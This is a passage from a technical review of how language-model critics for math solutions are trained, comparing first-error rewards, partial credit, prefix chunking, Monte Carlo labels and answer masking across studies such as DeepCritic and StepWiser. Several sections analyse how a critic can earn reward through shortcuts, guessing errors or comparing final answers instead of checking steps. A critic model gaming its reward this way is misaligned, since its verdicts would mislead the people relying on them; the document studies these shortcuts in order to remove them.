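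| Critic | Average F1 | Errors located (Omni-MATH) | Valid solutions accepted (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 34.1 | 15.4% | 80.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 54.1 | 30.2% | 75.1% |
| Then trained on automatic labels | 63.5 | 45.8% | 64.3% |
| Then trained on human labels | 67.1 | 48.0% | 71.0% |

Fine-tuning on 4,500 critiques accounts for 20 of the 33 points the best version gained. The critic trained with human labels scored 3.6 points higher than the one trained with automatic labels, but there were also nearly three times as many human labels, so the difference doesn't measure the value of human labeling.

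The trained critics found many more errors, but they also rejected more valid solutions on the harder problems. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, acceptance of valid solutions rose from 82.4% to 94.3% with either kind of label. The reward favors accepting a solution when the critic is unsure, so it can't explain the extra rejections. The large share of flawed solutions in the seed data may have contributed, since acceptance on Omni-MATH had already fallen after fine-tuning.

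The automatic labels can miss a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues labeled such a solution as free of errors if more than half of the continuations sampled from each intermediate step reached the right answer. Solution B would probably pass this test, because its false claim about always losing 8 euros leads directly to the right answer, 192. The careful critic would then earn 0 for naming step 3, just as it did with an outcome label.

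### How much of the gain comes from the reward

*DeepCritic* has no control trained with a reward for verdicts alone, so it does not show how much the reward for naming the first wrong step adds. A controlled test would train the same fine-tuned model on the same 40,700 solutions and change only the reward.

Results from other studies allow only a rough comparison, because each study differs from *DeepCritic* in several ways. Fan and colleagues trained the same starting model with a verdict-only reward, and it soon got worse at locating errors, but they had not first fine-tuned it on critiques and used far fewer solutions. The *RL Tango* critic, also a Qwen2.5-7B model trained without step labels, averaged 43.9 on the four ProcessBench sets. *DeepCritic* averaged 66.3 on the same sets, but it had already reached 52.4 after fine-tuning, before training with the location reward began.

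Other results suggest that a critic can reach this level without the reward. *RefCritic* (2025) reports ProcessBench averages of 68 and 77 for two critics trained without step labels, although they had different starting models and a second reward for critiques that help repair the solution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that Yang, Chen and colleagues prompted but did not train, averaged 63.4 on their six sets, almost the same as the critic trained on automatic labels. The location reward may be most useful for starting models that do not yet reason well, but only a matched comparison could confirm this.

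The reward also leaves the explanation unchecked, as the opening example in *DeepCritic* shows. The problem concerns four consecutive even numbers, starting with *x*, whose sum is a perfect square, so 4*x* + 12 = *y*². The solution's second step claims that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The trained critic rejects this step on the grounds that *y* only has to be even. But the claim is true. Writing *y* = 2*k* gives *x* = *k*² − 3, and since *x* is even, *k* must be odd, so 2*k* − 2 and 2*k* + 2 are both divisible by 4. At worst, the step lacks a justification. *DeepCritic* marks the step as erroneous, so a critic would earn the full reward for rejecting it with this faulty argument.

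### Partial credit

A reward of 0 or 1 treats a critic that misses the error by one step the same as one that picks a step at random. A trainer could give half a point for naming a neighboring step. In solution A, however, this would reward the answer-comparer, which names step 4 because the wrong total first appears there. An error's consequences often appear in the next step, so credit for near misses can bring back the shortcut that the reward was meant to remove.

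In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a critic to quote the first wrong step instead of giving its number. The critic earns 0.8 for correctly accepting a valid solution. For correctly rejecting an invalid one, it earns 0.6 plus a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its quote overlaps with the labeled step. They argue that a 0-or-1 reward would encourage the critic to answer "correct" too often, because that is the easier way to earn full marks.

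Similar wording is a poor guide to whether the critic found the error. The labeled step in solution A is "20% of 160 is 40". The guesser names step 1, "20% of 200 is 40", which shares four of five words with the labeled step. If we count the overlap word by word, the guesser earns 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The answer-comparer's step, "160 + 40 = 200", shares only two of five and earns 1.0, while the careful critic earns 1.6. The mean is 1.33, so the guesser's invented fault gets a small positive advantage and training reinforces it.

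The reward amounts also favor rejection. If the average overlap on wrong solutions is *v*, rejecting has the higher expected reward when the probability *w* that the solution is wrong exceeds 0.8 / (1.4 + *v*). With an average overlap of 0.6, the critic should reject any solution that it considers more than 40% likely to be wrong. These amounts matter most in the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, since the division largely cancels differences in scale between inputs.

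Tian and colleagues' results with that version fit this pattern. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 5,760 solutions, half of them correct, and tested its verdicts on solutions to MATH problems. After training, it accepted 8.0% of wrong solutions, down from 52.5%, but rejected 37.7% of correct ones, up from 18.1%. Its ProcessBench F1 rose from 26.6 to 40.2. The partial credit may not have made the critic stricter, because they did not train one with the plain reward for comparison, and *DeepCritic*'s critics also became stricter on hard problems with a plain reward.

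Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the updates. The critics they tested tended to accept solutions that resembled their own writing and reject unfamiliar ones, so the researchers gave more weight to outputs that went against this tendency and averaged the updates for correct and incorrect solutions separately. Wrong rejections fell to 28.8% and F1 rose to 42.2.

Partial credit could also depend on the kind of mistake the critic names. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a judge model to sort each claimed error into one of four categories. A new error (step 3 in solution A) would still be wrong if every earlier step were right. A propagated error (step 4) is sound reasoning from an earlier wrong result, and a restatement (step 5) repeats such a result. The fourth category is for steps that are correct (step 1). A reward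 based on these categories could give the answer-comparer some credit and the guesser none, but every critique would then need a call to the judge, which can also make mistakes.

### Long solutions, unclear boundaries and expensive labels

The location reward gives a weak signal on long solutions. If each sampled critique earns the reward with probability *p*, the probability that all *G* critiques in a group get the same reward, and so teach the critic nothing, is

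*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*,

as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. With *DeepCritic*'s groups of eight, a critic that guesses verdicts at random wastes less than 1% of groups. If it picks at random among five steps and "no error", it wastes 23%, and with 30 steps it wastes 77%.

This is one reason to fine-tune before reinforcement learning. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct located 15.4% of the errors on Omni-MATH, and at that rate about 26% of groups would be wasted. The fine-tuned model located 30.2%, which would reduce the wasted share to about 6%. The real shares are higher because some errors are much harder to find than others. Yang, Chen and colleagues also kept only training solutions with a certain range of step counts, since critiques of longer ones would have exceeded their length limit. Their results therefore provide little evidence about training on very long solutions.

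The reward also depends on how the solution is divided into steps. If steps 3 and 4 of solution A were a single step, the answer-comparer would earn full reward for the same critique. Finer steps make the label more informative but also easier to dispute, for instance when a solution misreads the problem in one line and doesn't use the misreading until a later one.

Clear rules can limit such disputes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had annotators find the first mistake in the records of software agents, judging each step only on what the agent knew at the time. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a record contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. Agreement can be much lower in mathematics, as it was on the hardest ProcessBench problems.

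Both kinds of label take a lot of work to produce. Human annotators have to read each solution up to its first error, or check every step if the solution is valid. Monte Carlo labels require a lot of computation instead.

Finally, this training doesn't teach the critic to look beyond the first error. *DeepCritic* instructs the critic to stop there, and neither its seed critiques nor its reward covers later steps. This is efficient if the critic only has to reject bad solutions, but it is a drawback if a solution's author wants to know everything that needs fixing, or if the first error is trivial.

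### Fatal and recoverable errors

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, object to first-error labels. Their benchmark includes 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They argue that such proofs often contain minor slips before a more serious failure, so the earliest problem is not always the one that invalidates the proof.

Suppose a proof has *n* in place of *m* in step 2 and assumes its conclusion in step 9. If the first-error label is 2, a critic that points out only the notation slip earns a reward of 1, while one that misses the slip but finds the circular argument earns 0, although its critique is far more useful. The label "no error" has a similar problem if annotators count every slip, because a sound proof with one typo then gets the same kind of label as a false one, and the critic learns to reject it.

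Kong and colleagues therefore had experts read each proof to the end and distinguish fatal errors, which invalidate the overall argument, from recoverable ones, which are local and can be fixed with a small correction or some added justification. The experts recorded the steps with recoverable errors and the first step with a fatal one, along with a full analysis and suggested corrections.

In the coat example, step 3 of solution A is fatal because the wrong amount carries through to the answer. Step 3 of solution B is arguably recoverable, since replacing "always lose 8 euros" with "lose 4%, which is 8 euros here" would repair it. With separate labels for fatal and recoverable errors, a careful critic could report the error in solution B and still accept the solution, instead of having to choose between naming a real error and giving the expected verdict.

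The distinction between the first error and the error that spoils the answer matters most for long proofs. In a short calculation they are usually the same, so a single step index may be enough. For Rahman and colleagues' agents, which worked on tasks outside mathematics, the first mistake was often decisive, but far from always. They still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, even though the annotation rules counted only mistakes that led away from a solution.

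Full annotation takes more work because experts cannot stop at the first error. They must also judge whether each error is fatal, and they may disagree about, for example, a skipped justification. A compromise that takes less work is to label only the first fatal error and neither reward nor penalize the critic's remarks about smaller ones. The critic would still have to read past the smaller errors to find the fatal one. Kong and colleagues used the full annotations to train their own critic, with a second model comparing its critiques to the experts' analyses.

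### What learning theory says about first-error labels

First-error labels contain a lot of information for their size. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) derive how many labeled solutions a learner needs to train a verifier. Their verifier is a function that reads the problem and the solution up to some step and answers yes or no to whether that step is valid. The learner runs it on step 1, then on steps 1 and 2, and so on, and the first "no" marks the error. The verifier succeeds on a solution if it accepts every step before the first error and rejects the step with the error. Its answers on later steps do not count.

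Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set *H* of possible verifiers, one of which is perfect, and picks any that makes no mistakes on *m* labeled solutions. A bad verifier, one that fails on more than a share ε of new solutions, has at most a (1 − ε)^*m* chance of passing all *m*. This is no more than e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad verifier in *H* passes is therefore at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*), where |*H*| is the number of verifiers. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

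*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million possible verifiers, 369 labeled solutions are enough to get the error rate below 5% with 99% confidence. With a billion, the number rises only to 507.

Infinite sets need a different measure of size, the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the verifiers can label in every possible way. The number of solutions then grows in proportion to (1/ε)(*d* log *T* + log(1/δ)), where *T* is the maximum number of steps. Raising *T* from 8 to 64 only doubles *d* log *T*, because log 64 is twice log 8.

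This is compatible with the earlier finding that long solutions make the reward sparse. The theorems concern how many labels are needed to tell good verifiers from bad ones, and assume that the learner can find a verifier that fits those labels. GRPO has to find one by trial and error, and gets no training signal from a group in which every guess is wrong. Long solutions may therefore need much more computation, even if they need few extra labels. The theorems also assume perfect labels, which neither human annotators nor Monte Carlo sampling provide.

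The guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source as the training data. It no longer holds if a solver keeps revising the steps the critic rejects until the critic accepts the solution. A critic that misses 5% of flawed solutions has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 independent flawed attempts. Revised solutions may also differ from those in the training data, which makes the critic more likely to misjudge them.

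Balcan and colleagues therefore study a stricter goal, a verifier that on most problems accepts no flawed solution. If each problem has only a few reference solutions and the learner sees all of them, the number of problems needed still grows with the logarithm of |*H*|, provided there are finitely many possible steps. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees only one per problem, the number can grow in proportion to |*H*|. For the million verifiers above, it could rise from hundreds of examples to roughly a million.

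The verifier in these theorems is not given the steps after the one it judges. *DeepCritic*'s critic is given the whole solution, and one critique printed in the paper shows how this can interfere with checking. The problem asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. Step 3 of the solution claims that multiplying the remainders of 2^*n* and 2^(*n*+1) gives the remainder of 2^(*n*+2). This is false for *n* = 0, since 1 × 2 = 2 but 2² = 4. The critic judges the pattern correct. It then solves the problem, gets 1, and objects that step 3 gives 3, although the solution does not reach that answer until step 5. It finally accepts step 3 and attributes the same wrong answer to step 4.

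## Training on chunks and prefixes of solutions

Later steps can mislead a critic even when the reward depends on naming the right step, as they did in *DeepCritic*'s remainder problem. One remedy is to show the critic only the problem, the steps so far and one new chunk of reasoning, and have it judge just that chunk. Xiong and colleagues trained their StepWiser critics this way.

### What the critic can no longer see

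Suppose the critic has to judge step 3 of solution A, "20% of 160 is 40", and sees only the coat problem and the first three steps. The answer-comparer can still work out that the coat costs 192 euros, but it has nothing to compare that with because the solution has not reached an answer yet. To judge the step, it has to calculate 20% of 160, which is the check the trainer wanted.

The last chunk is an exception because it contains the final answer. A critic can also compare an intermediate result with its own working, which is close to real checking but may lead the critic to reject a solution that uses a different method.

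A critic that guesses can still earn the reward, which is 1 if its verdict on the chunk matches the chunk's label and 0 otherwise. For example, it can reject a faulty step 3 for an invented reason. But each critique now covers a single chunk, so mistaken remarks about step 1 no longer receive the same advantage as a correct diagnosis of step 3.

Cutting solutions off doesn't make the learning problem easier in principle. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that learn from corrections, and proves that finding the first error and judging whether a prefix is correct are equally hard to learn. An algorithm for either task can be turned into one for the other, with the same limits on how often it accepts bad reasoning or rejects good reasoning. Using an error-finding algorithm to judge prefixes assumes that there is a step every candidate verifier rejects. This step is added to the end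 of the prefix, where it is the first error only if the prefix was correct. If prefixes help in practice, it is probably because they remove shortcuts.

### Dividing a solution into chunks

Many pipelines split solutions at blank lines, which often puts "for the second term, we have:" in one step and the equation in the next. A critic given only one of these has little to judge.

Xiong and colleagues therefore taught the solver to mark its own chunks. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divided these into chunks that each served one purpose, and the researchers discarded any division that altered the text. After being fine-tuned on the rest, the 7B solver wrote 6.8 chunks per solution on average, compared with 9.9 steps before. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, stayed at 73.3%.

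How solutions are divided also affects the critic's performance. A 1.5B model trained with reinforcement learning on chunks averaged 36.1 and 36.2 on ProcessBench under two labeling rules, compared with 32.4 and 31.0 when trained on steps split at blank lines.

### Turning success rates into labels

For the labels, Xiong and colleagues selected 40,000 problems that the solver sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. After every chunk of every sampled solution, the solver wrote 16 new continuations. The share that reached the right answer estimates the success rate *Q* from that point. Let *Q*₀ be the rate before a chunk and *Q*₁ the rate after it. They tried three rules for calling the chunk good:

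- **Absolute:** *Q*₁ > 0, so one successful continuation is enough.
- **Ratio:** *Q*₁ / *Q*₀ > γ, with γ = 0.8 for the 1.5B model and 0.7 for the 7B model.
- **Relative effective reward:** *Q*₁ + α(*B*₁ − *B*₀) > 0, where *B* = 1 − (1 − *Q*)⁴ is the chance that at least one of four continuations succeeds. They set α to 0.4 for the 1.5B model and 0.8 for the 7B model.

Suppose 14 of 16 continuations succeed after step 2 of solution A, and 3 of 16 succeed after step 3 because they correct the slip. Step 3 is good under the absolute rule, since 3 is more than 0. It is bad under the ratio rule, since the ratio is 0.1875 / 0.875 = 0.21, far below either threshold.

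*B*₀ is almost 1 and *B*₁ is 0.564, a drop of 0.436. The effective reward is 0.1875 minus α times this drop. With α = 0.8 it is 0.1875 − 0.348 = −0.16, which makes the step bad, but with α = 0.4 it is 0.1875 − 0.174 = +0.01, which makes the same step good.

The table adds two cases with invented success rates, using the 7B settings. One is the false claim in step 3 of solution B, and the other is a valid step that commits the solver to a harder calculation.

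| Step | Successes before → after | Absolute | Effective | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, step 3 (wrong) | 14 → 3 | good | bad | bad |
| Solution B, step 3 (wrong) | 14 → 16 | good | good | good |
| Valid step towards a harder calculation | 14 → 8 | good | good | bad |

The ratio rule needs a special case when no continuation from before the chunk succeeds, because it would divide by zero. In that case, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies a ratio rule to reasoning about software tests, counts a step as good if at least half of the continuations after it succeed.

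Sampling error can also make a harmless step look bad. Suppose the true success rate is 50% both before and after a step. With 16 independent continuations from before the step and 16 from after it, a threshold of 0.8 will label the step bad about 28% of the time, and a threshold of 0.7 about 17% of the time. *GenPRM* (2025), another critic that judges solutions step by step, reduces this error by sampling 32 to 128 continuations per step, with the most for the hardest problems.

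### Results, and the comparison with RL Tango

Xiong and colleagues trained each critic with GRPO for 800 steps. The table gives the critics' average scores on ProcessBench, as well as scores for versions that lack one part of the method. The classifiers learned from the same kinds of labels by ordinary fine-tuning and output only a judgment.

| Training | Labeling rule | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
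| Full method | effective | 34.8 | 61.9 |
| Full method | ratio | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| Full method | absolute | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| No written reasoning | ratio | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| No label balancing | ratio | not reported | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuning on selected critiques instead of reinforcement learning | ratio | 23.1 | not reported |
| Classifier | effective | 29.2 | 39.7 |
| Classifier | ratio | 24.1 | 35.7 |

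The two relative rules clearly beat the absolute one for the 7B model but not for the 1.5B model. In *GenPRM*, which fine-tuned a 7B reasoning model on critiques, the gap was smaller, with scores of 75.2 for a ratio threshold of 0.8 and 73.2 for the absolute rule. Raising the threshold to 1 lowered the score to 72.3, probably because many harmless steps then get a bad label by chance alone.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends the absolute rule but compares it only with higher fixed cutoffs, from 1/8 to 7/8. A fixed cutoff of one half marks nearly every step of a hard problem as bad, whereas a ratio accounts for how hard the problem already was.

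Xiong and colleagues also compare their 61.9 with the 43.9 of *RL Tango*, whose critic was rewarded for whole-solution verdicts. They conclude that step-level supervision gives a much richer signal. The comparison does not isolate that factor, because the two critics differed in other ways. StepWiser started from an instruction-tuned model further trained on chunked solutions, while *RL Tango*'s critic started from a base model with no fine-tuning. The problems came from different datasets. *RL Tango*'s critic received roughly 107 updates, counting its warm-up, compared with 800 steps for StepWiser. It also judged each solution in one pass, while StepWiser judges every step separately and so uses more computation on each solution.

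The definitions of F1 also differ slightly. Xiong and colleagues group the solutions by whether the final answer is right rather than whether every step is valid, which produces groups of 200 and 500 that fit their percentages. The two versions of F1 could differ a lot on Omni-MATH, where many right answers follow a wrong step. They should nearly agree on GSM8K, where StepWiser still leads by 72.4 to 53.1, so the lead is real, though its cause is unclear.

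Xiong and colleagues don't report training the same starting model on the same solutions with a verdict-only reward, which is needed to isolate the effect of the step-level reward. They also don't report a run that keeps the chunk labels but shows the critic the whole solution, which is needed to measure the effect of hiding later steps.

Fan and colleagues' comparison matches the starting models more closely, and it supports the opposite conclusion. A Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on Monte Carlo labels with the *SCAN* method averaged 61.7, compared with 63.8 for prompting the same model and 77.7 for verdict-only training. But the *SCAN* model outputs scores without written reasoning, so the result doesn't settle the question for critics that write critiques.

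### Balanced labels and varied outputs

The StepWiser results give clearer evidence about how to train on chunk labels. The absolute rule labeled 70.2% of the 1.5B solver's chunks good, and the ratio rule labeled 56.5% good, so a critic can earn reward on most chunks by accepting everything. Xiong and colleagues randomly discarded good chunks until the two labels were equally common.

Without this step, the 7B critic's average fell from 60.5 to 47.9 with the ratio rule, and by similar amounts with the other two rules. The critic had become biased towards answering "correct". On GSM8K with the ratio rule, the share of errors it located fell from 66.5% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on solutions with right answers rose from 80.0% to 95.5%. A model that critiques its own work can have the same bias. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), where one model alternates between reasoning and critique,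 only 4% of judgments were negative after fine-tuning. Rewarding the critiques raised this to 21%, still below the true share of 29%.

A drawback of balancing is that it trains the critic to expect errors in half of all chunks, far more often than they occur in most solutions. False alarms also add up when the critic judges each step separately. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) writes the probability that a solution is correct as a product of step probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps are correct. By the same multiplication, a critic that accepts 95% of valid steps will accept only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of valid six-step solutions.

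This may explain why the best StepWiser critic was right on only 74.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers, although very few of those contain a wrong step. *DeepCritic*, which reads the whole solution once, accepted 94.3% of the valid ones. A trainer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms could keep more good chunks in the training data, or have the critic judge each chunk several times and take a majority vote. Eight votes raised the StepWiser average from 61.9 to 64.1.

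A yes-or-no verdict also makes it easy for all the critiques in a group to agree. Xiong and colleagues sampled four critiques per chunk. If each is right with probability 0.9, all four get the same reward 66% of the time, and the group then provides no training signal for GRPO. The 7B critic's outputs soon lost their variety, and training stalled after about 200 steps.

The remedy was to change GRPO's limit on how far an update can move each token's probability, allowing increases of up to 28% but decreases of only 20%. This technique, known as clip-higher, gives rare outputs more room to become common. The training reward then rose further, but the paper does not report a ProcessBench score without the change.

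Written reasoning added 12.6 points to the 7B critic's score but only 1.9 to the 1.5B critic's. Without reasoning, the 7B critic still scored 47.9, well above the classifier's 35.7. By contrast, Fan and colleagues' critic learned almost nothing from training on verdicts alone when it had to answer without reasoning. Chunk labels may therefore be able to teach a critic that doesn't reason in writing, although the two experiments used different models and data.

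### A recoverable state is not a valid step

A Monte Carlo label depends on what a particular solver can do next. *SCAN* points out that a model trained on such labels estimates the chance that this solver will reach the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explicitly defines the quality of a step in this way, as the probability of a right final answer given the problem and the steps so far.

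All three rules accept the false claim in solution B, and hiding the answer from the critic does not help, because the answer still determines the label. A valid step can also get a bad label because the solver fails to finish the problem. If the true success rate after a valid step is 10%, all 16 continuations will fail 18.5% of the time, and even the lenient absolute rule will label the step bad. A stronger solver would finish more often, so the same step can get a different label with a different solver.

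*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* measures the damage by labeling the same 860,000 solutions in two ways and training a 7B classifier on each set of labels. The classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels averaged 40.1 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on labels from a larger model that read the steps averaged 46.5. A third classifier, trained on only 264,000 human-labeled solutions, averaged 56.5.

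On grade-school problems, the Monte Carlo labels were the best of the three. On Omni-MATH, however, the classifier trained on them accepted only 54.4% of valid solutions and located 12.1% of errors, compared with 95.4% and 22.3% for the classifier trained on the larger model's labels. The solver's failures on hard problems may have caused valid steps to be labeled "bad", which would explain the many rejections of valid solutions.

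A trainer can remove some of this noise by keeping only solutions on which a judge model agrees with the Monte Carlo labels. This filter kept about 40% of the data in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models*, and the classifier trained on what remained did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *GenPRM* applied a similar filter and discarded about 51% of its data. But filtering deletes disputed solutions without correcting their labels, so if the judge spots the false claim in solution B, the critic never trains on it.

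### Other critics trained on prefixes

*GenPRM* trains its critic by fine-tuning alone. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, writes an analysis of each step and a short program to test it, then revises the analysis if the program's output disagrees. The critic learns to produce the same analyses and reads its earlier ones as it moves through the solution. The 7B version averaged 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 60.0 for a version trained on the same data to output only yes or no. GenPRM started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that was stronger at reasoning than StepWiser's starting model, so its higher score than StepWiser's does not show that fine-tuning beats reinforcement learning.

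In *SPC* (2025), a model called the "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step so that it contains an error. The critic then sees the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step. The critic earns +1 for detecting the error and −1 for missing it, and the generator earns the opposite.

To make sure the planted errors are real, *SPC* counts a rewritten step as an error only if a solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. This test is much stricter than StepWiser's. It excludes many harmless rewrites, but also errors that a solver can repair. Step 3 of solution A would not qualify, because 3 of the 16 continuations recover.

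The critic started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on about 21,800 critiques of human-labeled steps. *SPC* tests it on equal numbers of right and wrong steps from ProcessBench, with all text after each step removed, so the scores aren't comparable with F1 scores. Average recall was 62.8% for the original model with prompting, 70.8% after fine-tuning and 77.7% after two rounds of the game. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 75.2% with prompting alone.

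The game only helped while the two sides were evenly matched. After the first round, the new generator fooled the new critic just 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered recall from 76.8% to 72.0%. The final recall of 77.7% came from training on games between the new generator and the original critic, in which the generator fooled the critic 32.5% of the time.

### Guiding a solver

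A prefix critic can work while the solver is still writing a solution, because it doesn't need the later steps. Xiong and colleagues had the critic check each chunk as the solver produced it. If the critic rejected a chunk, the solver discarded it and tried again, up to five times. With the ratio rule, average accuracy on MATH500 and a set of held-out problems rose from 57.4% to 63.3% for the 7B solver and from 31.2% to 36.9% for the 1.5B solver.

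The best 7B classifier reached 61.5%, so a lead of more than 20 points on ProcessBench shrank to less than two when the task was to reach correct answers. The search also takes more compute, since the 7B solver discarded about 295 tokens for every 653 it kept, not counting the critic's own text.

The critic can also select training data. Xiong and colleagues used it to choose the highest-scoring solution from several with correct answers, then fine-tuned the 7B solver on the chosen solutions. The solver's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0%. Selecting by final answer alone raised it to 60.9%.

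*SPC* compares using computation to retry steps its critic rejects with using it for majority voting. On MATH500, retries raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.0%, slightly above the 82.0% from a majority vote over five solutions. Combining the two gave 85.2%. On AIME 2024, retries alone did not help a stronger reasoning model, which scored 52.6% with them and 53.8% without the critic.

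Monte Carlo labels suit this use better than they suit auditing. Whether a solver should continue depends on its own chance of success, and an error it will probably repair may not be worth a retry. Auditing, whether by a teacher or a proof checker, requires determining whether the step is true.

### Labeling costs and errors across the whole argument

Xiong and colleagues spent about 14 days on labeling for the 7B model and five days on reinforcement learning, both on eight A100 GPUs. The 1.5B solver's data contained about 3.5 million chunks, which at 16 continuations each comes to roughly 55 million samples. They did not train on models that reason at length because labeling would take far more compute, since splitting these models' output at blank lines often gives over 150 steps.

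Binary search can reduce the number of checks needed to find the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this approach, which comes from an earlier method, OmegaPRM. The labeler samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If some succeed, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. A solution with 150 steps then needs about eight checks instead of 150. Binary search suits the absolute rule, but the ratio rule needs success rates before and after every chunk.

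Continuations can also test a critic after training, with much less compute. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) had a solver restart from the steps that their model flagged in failed solutions. The results indicated real errors at those steps, while restarts from randomly chosen steps did not.

Some errors are not visible in any single chunk. Suppose step 2 of a proof states a lemma to be proved later. A critic that sees only the first two steps must either reject a step that may turn out to be fine or accept one that the proof may never justify. A proof might also handle even numbers correctly but never return to odd ones. Each chunk is valid, and the gap appears only when the proof concludes that every case is covered. The critic sees the full argument at the last chunk, but StepWiser instructs it to look for explicit errors in the new chunk, and that chunk's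 label depends on the final answer.

A critic that takes the earlier steps as given can also repeat their mistakes. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the problem mentions a girl's math and science books without saying that she has two of each, but the solution's earlier steps assume that she does. The critic correctly accepts the next chunk, which only gives the weight of the English book, and earns the full reward for it, even though its critique lists "2 math books and 2 science books" among the facts in the problem.

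## Hiding the final answer and adding right answers with wrong steps

Masking a solution's final answer hides only the number that the critic could compare with its own answer. The critic can still read the whole derivation, which it can't do when the solution is cut off. Masking doesn't change the labels, so solution B still counts as correct despite its false step. Fixing this requires adding solutions with right answers and wrong steps, and labeling them by their steps.

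### What a masked solution still gives away

A trainer masks solution A by changing step 5 to "The answer is (hidden)" and keeping the label "incorrect". This hides very little, because the answer still appears in step 4, where 160 + 40 = 200. Masking every 200 in the solution would also remove the starting price from step 1, "20% of 200 is 40".

*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates the point where a solution first reveals the right answer. It uses a plain text search only for AIME problems, whose answers are integers. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a judge model finds the earliest passage that states the full answer. A judge model could distinguish the starting price from the answer in solution A, but this would not help much, because any critic can add 160 and 40 even if the sum in step 4 is hidden.

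As with prefixes, a critic can solve the problem itself and compare intermediate values. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that reasoning models prompted as critics sometimes try to solve the problem from scratch, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the critic to do so and use its own solution as the reference. On masked solution A, such a critic would get 32 for the price rise, see 40 in step 3 and correctly identify that step as wrong. But it might reject a valid solution that multiplies 200 by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, because that solution never mentions 32.

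Masking can also hide the only error. Suppose a solution correctly calculates 160 + 32 = 192 and then writes "The answer is 182". With the last line masked, the critic sees no error, but the label is still "incorrect". The careful critic accepts the solution and earns 0, while the guesser invents an error and earns 1. A trainer with first-error labels can drop every solution whose first error is in the masked text. Without those labels, software can at least drop solutions whose final answer differs from the last calculated value.

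### Experiments with masked and swapped answers

No published experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a math critic on solutions with masked answers. The closest direct test swaps the answers instead of masking them, and uses supervised training. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) trained Llama-2 7B to output the probability that a solution is correct, without writing a critique. The problems were yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which require combining several facts.

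They built three training sets of equal size. All used solutions with wrong answers as negative examples, but the positive examples differed:

- wrong solutions in which they had replaced the final answer with the correct one;
- solutions with correct answers, whatever their reasoning;
- solutions with correct answers and reasoning that GPT-4 judged valid.

At test time, each verifier chose among five solutions to each question. One was valid, two had the right answer but invalid reasoning, and two had the wrong answer. Choosing at random finds the valid one 20% of the time, and the verifier trained on swapped answers did little better. Its positive and negative examples contained the same kind of failed reasoning, so it could tell them apart only by the answer. The verifier trained on valid reasoning did clearly better than the one trained on answer labels. As Kawabata and Sugawara replaced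 more of the answer-labeled examples with validated ones, the verifier chose the valid solution more often, but it chose a right answer hardly more or less often than before.

This swap is the opposite of masking because it makes the answer the only useful cue. It shows that a verifier learns little about reasoning from such data. None of the three sets hid the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that masking would help.

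Other evidence comes from models that solve problems instead of judging solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, gave five reasoning models problems with worked solutions. The models answered 77.0% of the problems correctly when the solution included the answer, 57.9% when a placeholder replaced the answer throughout, and 46.5% when the researchers cut every sentence that revealed it. Given only the problem, they answered about 29% correctly. Hiding the answer therefore removed a strong cue, but the rest of the solution still helped substantially.

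Yu and colleagues also delete the answer from a solver's reasoning and ask a second model to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without it. They count the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. Adding this test and their truncation test to the reward improved the reasoning on both measures without reducing accuracy. Reasoning that leads a reader to the answer is useful in a solver, but it makes the hidden answer easier to recover in masked training data.

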